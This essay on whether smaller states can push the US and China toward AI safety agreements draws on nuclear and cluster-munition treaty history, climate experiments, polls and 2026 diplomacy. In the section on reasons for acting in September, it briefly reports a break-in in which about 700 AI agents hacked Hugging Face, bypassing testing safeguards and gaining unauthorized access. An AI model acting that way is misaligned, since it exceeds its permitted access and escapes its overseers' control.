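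The United States pressed other countries to stay out of the treaty banning nuclear weapons, but succeeded only with those that wanted its protection. In October 2016 it urged NATO members to vote against holding talks on the treaty and to stay away if they went ahead. Sweden, which was not yet in NATO, voted for the treaty in 2017 but decided not to sign after American officials warned that signing would damage military cooperation. In 2020, when the treaty was close to the 50 ratifications it needed, the United States wrote to governments that had ratified, urging them to withdraw. None did, and the treaty entered into force in January 2021.

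No nuclear power has given up a weapon because of the ban. SIPRI estimates that China had 270 warheads in 2017 and at least 600 by 2025. The ban's clearest effects are smaller, such as the 2018 decision by ABP, the Dutch civil servants' pension fund, to sell its shares in companies that make nuclear weapons. Such decisions may embarrass a company, but governments pay for nuclear weapons and can keep their suppliers in business.

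The nuclear ban treaty's first review conference ended in New York on 4 December 2026. Members adopted a declaration and nine decisions by consensus (Arete News, *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside*, 2026). They agreed on an international mechanism to help victims but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. In the declaration, they challenged "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" and expressed alarm that countries were relying more on deterrence and modernising their arsenals (Jiji Press, *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026).

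Parke (2026), in *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review*, reported that 101 states had signed or joined the treaty and that more countries attended the conference than any earlier meeting. Melissa Parke leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which promoted the treaty, and she presented the conference as a success. It was a success for the treaty's members, but they could agree so readily because no nuclear power was there to object, and their declaration suggests that the powers outside the treaty were moving away from disarmament.

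### Stigma or a separate camp

Supporters of these treaties say that stigma takes decades to work and often affects companies before governments. The best example may be Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, which stopped production in 2016, citing falling orders and the political climate. The United States did not join the treaty, but for several years no American company made the weapons. Stigma probably contributed to Textron's decision, though the loss of foreign customers would have been a good commercial reason by itself.

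Critics reply that such treaties divide governments into two camps and let the great powers avoid negotiating. The history of nuclear talks supports this only modestly. The Conference on Disarmament had produced no treaty since the test ban talks of 1996, so the 2017 ban can hardly have caused the stalemate. Forums that include the great powers and require consensus often fail even when there is no rival treaty. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) describes similar trouble in the 2026 talks on autonomous weapons.

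Cluster munitions give the critics a stronger example. In 2011 the United States, with Russian and Chinese support, proposed a weaker agreement that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. The Americans said it would cover about half their stock. Around 50 governments, most of which had joined the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions, blocked the proposal because it would have made the newer weapons look acceptable. They may have been right, as the great powers could have treated the weaker rules as permission to keep everything else. But to protect the 2008 ban, which the largest owners still reject, these governments turned down a limit those owners were prepared to accept.

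Neither the United States nor China has joined the landmine treaty in almost thirty years. The treaty changed American policy for a time and may have made both countries more careful. A coalition that needed both to accept binding limits within a few years could not count on stigma.

### Can stigma attach to AI?

Landmines were unusually easy to stigmatise because they had no civilian use, armies could manage without them, and photographs of injured children showed the harm. A frontier AI model, by contrast, might help one person write software and another plan an attack, so a campaign to stigmatise the whole technology would have to persuade people who use it every day.

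One use of a technology can be stigmatized without stopping its other uses. Governments still build nuclear reactors despite the stigma against nuclear weapons. Using AI to help terrorists make a biological weapon, or letting it launch nuclear missiles, would be a suitable target for stigma because almost nobody would defend it. Building superintelligence would be harder to stigmatize because companies can do it without announcing it, and the research looks much like ordinary work on better models. Breaking a numerical limit on training, like the one in MIRI's draft, is unlikely to provoke much public disgust.

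A visible accident might quickly turn public opinion against AI development. The stigma could then make it harder for developers to hire researchers or raise money, even in a country whose government opposed a treaty. But AI companies have far more to lose by stopping than Textron did when it gave up making cluster munitions, and a government that thought AI would decide its next war could fund the work itself.

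The withdrawals of 2025 suggest that exposed countries would stay in an AI treaty only while it seemed safe. Few of them can build superintelligence, so they would give up little at first by promising not to. A rule that barred Poland or Estonia from using advanced military AI while Russia used it would be much harder to keep. Members could reduce the risk of withdrawals by limiting the ban to the most dangerous development and allowing defensive uses.

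The dispute of 2011 could also recur. If smaller states adopted a complete ban on superintelligence and the superpowers later offered a narrow limit on AI-driven cyberattacks, some members of the ban treaty might reject the offer as a distraction. The smaller states could prevent this by stating in their treaty that members may support weaker agreements with non-members, provided those agreements do not authorise anything the treaty forbids.

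## Experiments, surveys and expert judgement

Researchers can't rerun the landmine talks without Canada to see what difference it made, but in a laboratory game or a survey they can change one condition at random and keep the others the same. The experiments below test separate steps in the argument, mostly on students or members of the public, and usually concern climate change. None compared the chances of a US-China agreement with and without a coalition of smaller states.

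### A danger line that nobody can place

Supporters of red lines for AI hope that fear of a shared catastrophe will make governments cooperate. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested a version of this idea on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, who played in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to 20 poker chips for a common pool, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1, and every chip in the pool paid each player €0.05. If the pool held fewer than 150 chips at the end, every player lost €15.

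Before buying, the players proposed a target for the group and made non-binding pledges. An equal share was 15 chips, which cost €6. A player who kept the €6 while everyone else paid would have left the group short and lost €15, so paying made sense as long as the others did too. In the bargaining models, this is known as an assurance game.

The researchers then varied what the players knew. Some groups knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20. Others knew the loss but not the threshold, which a spinning wheel set between 100 and 200 chips after they had paid. The remaining groups knew neither. Ten groups played each version.

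| What was uncertain | Average chips pledged per group | Average chips bought per group | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Cooperation collapsed when players did not know where the threshold was. They pledged slightly more than those who knew it, but bought about half as much. When the threshold was known, nearly everyone kept their word, and in each of the two groups that failed, a single player had broken a pledge.

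The payoffs explain the collapse. Between 100 and 200 chips, each extra chip lowered the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to each player. Adding the usual €0.05, a chip was worth €0.20 to each player and €2 to all ten together, but once the cheap chips had run out, another one cost €1. As in a prisoner's dilemma, all the players would have gained if everyone had paid, but each did better by leaving it to the others.

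This problem is severe for AI red lines. Nobody knows how much training would produce a system that people could not control, so a developer can always believe that the next model is still safe. Writing a number into a treaty does not help much by itself. Developers had already trained dozens of models above the limit in MIRI's draft without a catastrophe, and a government could cite those models to justify going a little further.

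Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation in the Magdeburg experiment. This is mildly encouraging, since governments are unlikely to agree on how bad an AI disaster would be. But even the smallest possible loss in the game, €10, was more than the €6 cost of an equal share, so the students faced a different choice from a president who doubts there would be any disaster.

In a later experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg found that cooperation survived when the range of possible thresholds was narrow and failed when it was wide (*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*). Shared research that narrowed this range for AI could therefore help cooperation a great deal, although it might have no effect until the range was narrow enough. Smaller states could fund such research without needing any power over the United States or China.

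A disputed red line is still better than none. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* cites evidence that groups facing an uncertain threshold cooperate more than groups facing no threshold. But the extra effort may not be enough. Most of the Magdeburg groups that did not know the threshold bought fewer than 100 chips, which made disaster certain.

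Barrett and Dannenberg suggested trade restrictions like those in the Montreal Protocol as a remedy, but their experiment did not test them. It also left out a central feature of the AI race, since all ten players had the same money and none could win a prize by reaching the threshold first. Two governments might coordinate more easily than ten strangers, but the United States and China also hope to beat each other.

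### Does a first move bring others along?

The pressure-first view depends on some states acting before the rest. In other laboratory games with an uncertain threshold, groups coped better when members showed early that they were willing to contribute and when they shared the cost fairly. These results may exaggerate the effect of going first, because groups whose members make early offers may be ones that would have cooperated anyway.

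*Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* reports three experiments in ten countries with large carbon emissions. They tested whether one government's pledge to act increased support for ambitious climate policy among people in other countries. It did so only when the pledge was unconditional.

That result is a problem for the middle-power proposal, because its minimum participation clause makes the first signatories' promises conditional. Such promises might impress fewer people in the United States or China. Members could avoid this by accepting limits on their own developers at once and delaying only the trade penalties until the coalition was large enough. Accepting those limits would not be much of a sacrifice for countries with no frontier developers.

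Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, asked 708 American adults how the United States should change its fossil fuel use, depending on what most other countries did. They scored the answers from −100, for a large increase in American use, to 100, for a large cut. The average was 53 if other countries carried on as before, 64 if they made small cuts and just over 70 if they made large ones. The average did not fall if other countries used more fossil fuels. The volunteers, recruited online, were more Democratic than the country as a whole, but Republicans responded in much the same way.

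So some people follow a good example, at least on climate. But most Americans in the survey did not change their answer even when most other countries acted, and any coalition would start out much smaller than that.

### How much other countries' participation matters

Surveys have also tested how a treaty's membership affects its popularity. For *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation*, Bechtel and Scheve (2012) surveyed 2,000 adults each in France, Germany and Britain and 2,500 in the United States in the summer of 2012. Each person saw four pairs of imaginary climate treaties with randomly chosen terms and picked one treaty from each pair.

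People were 9 percentage points more likely to choose a climate treaty with 80 members than one with 20, and 15 points more likely to choose one with 160 than one with 20. Cost had a larger effect: raising it from 0.5% to 2% of GDP reduced support by about 25 points. *A new approach to making climate treaties work* (Jordan 2013), a Stanford press release about the published version, gives about 15 points for 80 members, but Jordan may have confused this with the figure for 160.

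The researchers also varied the share of world emissions that the members produced, from 40% to 80%. This share mattered less to people than the number of member countries. If voters judged an AI treaty in the same way, a long list of members might impress them even without the United States and China. That would help a coalition of smaller states win support at home, but it could also make a treaty popular before it was effective.

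A light sanction for missing targets raised support for a treaty in France and Germany but not in Britain or the United States, and a heavy one lowered support by about 5 points overall. Voters might therefore be uneasy about a coalition whose penalties went as far as complete economic isolation.

People who prefer a treaty with more members may still be willing to join a smaller one. Tingley and Tomz looked at a 2009 survey that asked people in the United States and 12 European countries whether they should do as much as possible about climate change even if others did less. On average, 79% said yes and 21% wanted to do no more than others. In a World Bank poll of 16 countries, an average of 86% wanted their country to act whether or not the others reached an agreement. The figure was 96% in China and 73% in the United States.

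Tingley and Tomz concluded that people have little interest in making emissions cuts conditional on cuts by others, but that many would support economic sanctions against polluters, especially those breaking a treaty. This modestly supports the idea that a treaty makes penalties easier to justify, although a country that never joined an AI treaty would not be breaking it.

Direct questions like these may understate the influence of other countries, because people like to say they would do the right thing anyway. Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout (2022), in *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*, avoided this by giving people different versions of one question. In April 2019 they asked 6,000 adults in France, Germany and Britain about a carbon tax. Among those told nothing about how well the tax would work, 53% approved if their own country acted alone and 59%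 if other major economies did the same. Among those told it would prevent only a few of the harms of climate change, the participation of other countries made almost no difference to approval.

These effects are real but small, and climate change may be a poor guide to AI. Cutting emissions alone means higher energy prices, but a country's leaders may think that stopping frontier AI development alone could mean losing a military advantage permanently. Support for limits on AI therefore probably depends more on what a rival does than support for a carbon tax does, and for the United States the relevant rival is China.

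### How governments can turn people against a treaty

A treaty that is popular with a superpower's public may not stay popular once the government argues against it. Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022), in *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, tested this on 1,219 Americans, using the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Some read one of three official arguments against joining the treaty, others read that people like them opposed it, and a control group read neither.

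In *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023) reran the original analysis and found no serious errors. They list the effect of each message on support for joining.

| Message | Change in support (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The treaty has weak enforcement and verification | −19.1 |
| The United States needs nuclear weapons as protection against other nuclear powers | −17.0 |
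| Other people in the reader's social group oppose it | −10.4 |
| The treaty undermines the Non-Proliferation Treaty | −8.4 |

In the control group, about 72% of women and 58% of men wanted the United States to join. Overall support was around 65%, so either of the first two messages would have turned a majority into a minority. The messages had little effect on views of nuclear weapons in general. People could still dislike the weapons but decide that this treaty was a bad way to get rid of them.

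If China had not joined an AI treaty, American officials could use the two strongest arguments against it, that nobody can check what Chinese developers are doing and that the United States needs powerful AI to defend itself. A treaty that included China and had good inspection would weaken both arguments considerably, which favours a superpower deal first, or at least work on verification before a public campaign. The experiment probably overstates the damage these arguments do, since none of the participants heard a reply from the treaty's supporters. In a real campaign, people would hear both sides many times.

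### What people want from AI rules

The best comparison of opinion in the superpowers and elsewhere comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, Britain, China, Germany, India, South Africa and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country. Participants chose between pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. Each proposal put safety or innovation first, relied on governments or companies, and applied nationally or internationally.

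Across all seven countries, people were 12 points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first. The preference for international over national rules was only about a quarter as large, though it was stronger for AI in war. People in Brazil, Britain, Germany, India and South Africa preferred international rules. But in the two countries where that preference would matter most, Chinese participants preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference.

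This resembles the governments' position. It is encouraging for anyone who wants India or Brazil in a coalition, since neither public seems to be an obstacle. It offers less hope that voters in the superpowers will demand a treaty, although indifference in the United States is easier to work with than hostility. The proposals did not cover superintelligence or specify which countries would take part, so Americans who were indifferent to "international" rules in general might feel differently about rules that bound China.

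American polls from the autumn of 2026 show that many people were worried about AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 30% of adults wanted American companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. In the same poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they delayed development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was moving too fast. About eight in ten considered it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

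The answers are less clear when a question mentions losing the lead. Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026) reports a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Yet they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk, and Trump's voters were particularly keen to stay ahead. In an April survey described in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), a majority of voters preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead.

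The difference may come from the wording, the sample or the months between the two polls. In both, Americans had to imagine restraint at the risk of falling behind, but a treaty would be meant to restrain both countries. A better test would describe the same limits to everyone and randomly split respondents into three groups. One group would be told nothing about other countries, the second that China had accepted the limits too, and the third that twenty smaller countries had joined but China had not. Comparing the groups would show how much of the public's hesitation a deal between the superpowers would remove, and how much a coalition without China could remove.

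Party differences also matter, because a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate. *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that 82% thought companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they could show it was controllable. The parties hardly differed on that, but Democrats were more favourable to international coordination, and Republicans were 11 points more favourable to export controls. If the United States were a member, a treaty that kept chips from non-members might appeal to both parties.

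So far the worry has put only limited pressure on politicians. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of Americans disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but that few thought either party was better at dealing with it. Voters who see no difference between the parties on AI have little reason to switch parties over it.

### From voters to governments

Leaders may not respond to these choices as voters do. Joshua Kertzer, a political scientist, compared experiments on ordinary citizens with the same experiments on political elites. The two groups reacted differently in only 19 of 162 comparisons, according to *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022). But many of the experiments may have had no effect on anybody, and Guntermann and Lenz warn that in that case the similar results are little evidence of whether leaders and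 citizens respond alike.

Even a leader who thinks like a voter sees secret intelligence, has to reassure allies and is lobbied by companies. Experts can take these influences into account, but their judgements are often too vague to check. In September 2026, shortly before Trump and Xi met, the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published expert commentary under a headline that began "Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI" and continued "Don't count them out either". Almost any result would have been consistent with that headline.

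A forecast is easier to judge if it gives a probability for a clearly defined event by a fixed date, such as the United States and China signing binding limits on AI training before 2030. To address who has to move first, forecasters would have to give two probabilities, one if a coalition of smaller states has formed by then and one if it has not. If they answered 25% and 10%, the gap would not prove that the coalition helped, because a serious AI accident would make both the coalition and the deal more likely. Forecasters would also have to say how much of the gap they attribute to the coalition itself.

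Tabletop exercises, in which officials or experts play governments in an invented crisis, reveal options and misunderstandings better than they estimate probabilities. One group may reach a deal because two players happen to get on well. To learn whether smaller states matter, organisers would have to run the same crisis several times, with and without a team that could withhold Dutch chipmaking machines or Korean memory chips. If a referee announced what the smaller states did, the other players would never have to bargain with them, and the exercise could not show whether those states would maintain an embargo under American or Chinese pressure.

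## AI diplomacy in 2025 and 2026

In September 2026, smaller states and the superpowers acted on AI safety in the same week. That week and the two months after it provide a short real-world test of whether one group influenced the other, which laboratory games and surveys can't measure. Because the governments' private papers aren't available, the test has to rely on dates, published texts and the reasons officials gave in public.

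### Where governments stood before September

By 2025, countries were publicly disagreeing over who should make the rules for AI. At an AI summit in Paris that February, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on open and inclusive AI, but the United States and Britain did not. In July China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation with headquarters in Shanghai. In September Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies.

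The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue between governments. It approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel writes reports and cannot regulate anyone, so the American vote was an objection to UN involvement itself. In the same month, the United States and China both endorsed the declaration of an AI summit in New Delhi. The declaration was voluntary and required little of them.

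Governments had also written one binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI. The Council, a human rights organisation, opened it for signature in September 2024, and the United States signed it at once, under President Biden. The convention requires members to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not cover national defence, and members may exempt national security and choose how to apply it to private companies. China took no part in the negotiations. Smaller states could therefore get an American signature on an AI treaty when the treaty did not restrict frontier development.

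### The September call

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, led the *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* of 21 September 2026. It makes three demands. Companies should adopt transparent safety procedures, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN members should "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross agreed thresholds of ability.

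The signatories' requests are modest and do not include a treaty, a limit on training or a penalty for anyone who refuses. Stubb said the choice was between competing, cooperating and slowing development down, and that he preferred cooperation.

President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) lists 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch, including two Finns and the president of the European Commission. Others soon joined, bringing the total to 26 countries by 25 September, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026). The first 20 countries produce about 15% of world GDP and include Germany, Canada, South Africa, Kenya and Singapore. Stanciuc noted the day after the launch that Britain, France, Japan and India were missing. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said that week that he wanted to broker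 a global AI agreement himself during Britain's coming G20 presidency.

On the evening of the launch, a Norwegian radio presenter asked the digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what an appeal changes. He replied that Norway had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political means it had, because a few companies in a few countries control the research frontier (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026, *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*). That is a fair description of a small state's position, but it is also an admission that the organisers had no plan for making the United States or China agree. None of the signatories, not even the Netherlands with its lithography machines, attached a condition to anything they could withhold.

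### The Security Council and Paris

France, which held the Security Council presidency that month, called a meeting on AI for 23 September. Council members took very different views of UN-led rules, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. The French foreign minister urged states to write rules together within the UN and to set up a global mechanism for governing AI. Britain's foreign secretary wanted governments to ensure that AI was safe and that companies were transparent. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and for equal attention to development and security. Russia's representative agreed that humans must stay in control but said that each state should decide on its own controls and that any dialogue should be based on consensus. Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said that rapid progress in frontier AI was no reason to pause.

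The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) describes the United States as rejecting international controls and China as supporting shared governance. China's position is easier to hold while the United States refuses, because nobody can then ask China to act on it. The September call asked for the kind of UN institution that China says it favours, but China did not sign it. China may have disliked the demand to give independent evaluators access to its companies' models, or the fact that most of the sponsors were American allies.

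Four outside speakers also addressed the Council. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist and co-chair of the UN panel, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted rapid incident reporting and common standards for measuring what models can do. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

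On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video, to agree a declaration on AI safety. The more reliable of two lists of signatories, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), names nine countries: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands, Bahrain, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Dutch government signed the declaration and published the names with the text. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) names only the first six, possibly from an earlier list. The number of companies is less certain. The Dutch page lists nine, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and Stanciuc adds a tenth, Sakana AI.

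The Paris declaration cites the September call as part of its groundwork, so the call influenced a later agreement, though neither superpower joined it. Only five of the call's first twenty countries signed in Paris. Britain, France and Japan, which had stayed out of the call, took part.

The Paris text is weaker than the call in some ways. It replaced mandatory testing with a promise by developers to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". It also dropped the UN institution, and the signatories agreed only to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" on incidents would help. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacked effective means of enforcement. But leading American developers promised to have ways of shutting down their models, even during training and internal use. The organisers had given up firmer demands to get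 companies that build frontier AI to take part. This was probably a good trade, since no developers had backed the call's demands on companies, but a company can drop a voluntary promise whenever a rival pulls ahead.

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, went further on 23 November and called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the deadline. The General Assembly could adopt such a framework by majority vote, but the vote would not bind the United States or China. The Security Council can bind states, but both countries have a veto there.

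### A channel between the superpowers

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, and later that year Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry confirmed afterwards that they had agreed to set up talks between the two governments, according to *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (Reuters, via AsiaOne, July 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at the time that the aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals.

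On Sunday 20 September 2026, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent then told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, and that the two leading AI powers needed to move "from opaque to more transparency" (Sedensky 2026, *Bessent*). Chinese state media mentioned only a discussion of AI. By the next morning Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal, and the talks had not covered American controls on chip exports (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

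Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. Xi told Trump that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths, "not guard against each other", and should jointly prevent the misuse of AI (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump*, 2026). The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which will hold its next session by November, and a communication channel for incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, so the name does not mean the two sides are discussing limits on AI that far exceeds human ability. China confirmed the channel and the November session on 26 September (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

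Trump and American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Independent checks on developers were also the first demand of the September call. But the administration was already discussing voluntary safety standards with American companies in July, two months before the call.

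In mid-November the United States signed a supply-chain pact with a group of allies, and China objected. Such a pact is hard to reconcile with Xi's request that the United States and China stop guarding against each other. Like the bargains that Forethought recommends, it also makes a coalition of smaller states harder to build. Australia and Singapore, which signed the September call, had already joined Pax Silica, an American initiative launched in December 2025 to secure the materials and chips that AI needs.

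When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month, the two governments described the result differently. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, without saying which, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. If Bessent is right, the agreement is broader than the 2024 one, which covered only nuclear weapons, but either government could very easily deny it later because neither has put it in writing.

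### Fourteen hours

The table puts the two strands side by side.

| Date in 2026 | Smaller states and the UN | United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| May | | Trump and Xi agree to start AI talks |
| 21 July | | Reuters reports that talks will take place in September |
| 20 September | | Bessent makes the notification proposal public |
| 21 September | Norway and Finland publish the call | |
| 23 September | Security Council meets on AI | |
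| 24 September | | Trump and Xi meet in Washington |
| 26 September | | Both governments confirm the incident channel |
| 29 September | | Trump and American companies sign the White House accord |
| 9 November | Nine governments sign the Paris declaration | |
| Mid-November | | United States signs the supply-chain pact |
| November | | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |
| 23 November | Guterres asks for a framework within a year | |

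The American notification proposal became public a little over 14 hours before the September call. *Bessent proposes US-China AI safety notifications in talks with Chinese vice premier* (Lawder and Slodkowski, 2026) went online at 01:23 Universal Time on 21 September, when it was still Sunday evening in New York. The Norwegian technology site Digi.no reported the call at 15:41 (*Norge tar initiativ til internasjonal KI-kontroll*, 2026), and Stubb's office published the text 13 minutes later.

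Publication of the call therefore cannot have prompted the proposal. The preparations might have, because collecting the signatures of 22 leaders takes time. Several signatories are close American allies, and Washington could well have known about the call for days. The earlier contacts matter more than the 14-hour gap. Trump and Xi had agreed on talks in May, and by July officials were planning to hold them before Xi's visit on 24 September. If smaller states influenced the decision to talk, they must have done so before May, and the campaign that produced the September call is not evidence that they did.

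The influence may even have run the other way. The Reuters story in July had made it public that the superpowers would discuss AI in September. Governments that wanted a say therefore had good reason to speak just before the summit, while world leaders were gathering in New York for the General Assembly.

Smaller states had a better chance to influence China's answer. China had not publicly accepted the American proposal when the call appeared, and it confirmed the channel five days later. It competes for the goodwill of countries such as Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan, all of which signed the call. But Xi was in Washington that week for a summit that both sides wanted to succeed, and this explains China's acceptance at least as well as pressure from smaller states does.

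### Other reasons to act in September

The break-in of July 2026 is the most obvious shared cause. About 700 OpenAI agents hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The September call refers to AI systems bypassing testing safeguards and gaining "unauthorized access to real-world systems". The break-in came too late to explain why the superpowers agreed in May to talk, but it could explain what they talked about. In May Bessent spoke of keeping models from non-state actors, and by September the main proposal concerned accidents and other incidents. None of Bessent's reported remarks that Sunday named the break-in, so this link is an inference from the order of events.

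Company leaders were a second influence. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay in favour of a slower pace, and Altman supported it. The September call mentions warnings from "scientists and executives", so the executives helped the smaller states make their case. They had less success with Trump, who rejected a slowdown, and the superpowers promised nothing about pace in their statements.

Trade explains the timing and setting of the AI proposal, which Bessent and He included in a weekend of economic talks. At those talks they also prepared a Board of Trade to manage tariffs. The summit later produced tariff relief on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and a two-month extension of the trade truce. An incident channel was easy to add because neither government had to give up any chips or models. The two sides also kept talking even though American agencies had accused six Chinese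 companies on 8 September of large-scale distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Both governments apparently wanted a calmer relationship enough to protect the talks, and would have wanted it even without the call.

Smaller states might still have influenced the terms. Some of what they asked for did appear on the superpowers' agenda.

| Subject | September call | American and Chinese statements up to November |
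|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | Governments share reports | A channel between the two governments |
| Testing before release | Mandatory, with independent evaluators | A topic for the dialogue |
| Human control | AI must remain under it | Xi says the same |
| International institution | UN members explore creating one | Not part of the announced plans |

The overlap on human control means little because a Chinese code of AI ethics used nearly the same words in 2021, and Biden and Xi applied the idea to nuclear weapons in 2024. Incident reporting is a closer match, but Bengio and Altman also called for it, and it is a natural response to a break-in.

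On 10 November Bessent said in New York that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before companies deploy them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. The day before, he had taken part in the Paris meeting, where independent evaluation was a central subject. That meeting may have influenced him, but he attributed the dialogue to Trump's instructions, and the White House accord had already committed American companies to outside checks six weeks earlier.

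No American or Chinese official quoted in these reports cited the smaller states' demands as a reason for acting. Bessent spoke of the "No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers", and Xi spoke of two countries with strong AI capabilities. Leaders do not always admit to outside influence, and in 1961 Kennedy expressed his worry about the United Nations mainly in private. Records of private discussions in 2026 might reveal similar influence. On the public evidence, the smaller states helped produce the Paris declaration and kept attention on testing and incidents, but they did not cause the US-China talks or visibly alter their timing.

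### Autonomous weapons

Smaller states have pressed for much longer for rules on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. The UN negotiations on these weapons are the most advanced on any use of AI. Governments have held them in Geneva since 2014 under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which failed to ban landmines. The convention's consensus rule still lets the United States, Russia or China block a proposal alone.

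In 2023 Guterres and the head of the International Committee of the Red Cross asked states to conclude a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. The members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons asked their expert group only to work out the elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding. Guterres's new request for an AI framework within a year covers a much wider subject and allows much less time.

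The General Assembly can adopt resolutions without consensus, and it has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. More than 150 states supported each resolution. The United States voted in favour in 2023 and 2024 and against in 2025, while China abstained in 2023 and 2025. The American vote changed after a change of president, even though pressure from smaller states had hardly changed and a large majority still supported the resolution.

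China's stated position is more favourable. Since 2018 it has said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. But its definition is so narrow that the ban would probably leave out most systems an army would want. For instance, it covers only weapons that nobody could stop once they had started. China can therefore speak in favour of a treaty that would do little to restrict its own forces, much as it speaks in favour of UN-led rules on AI.

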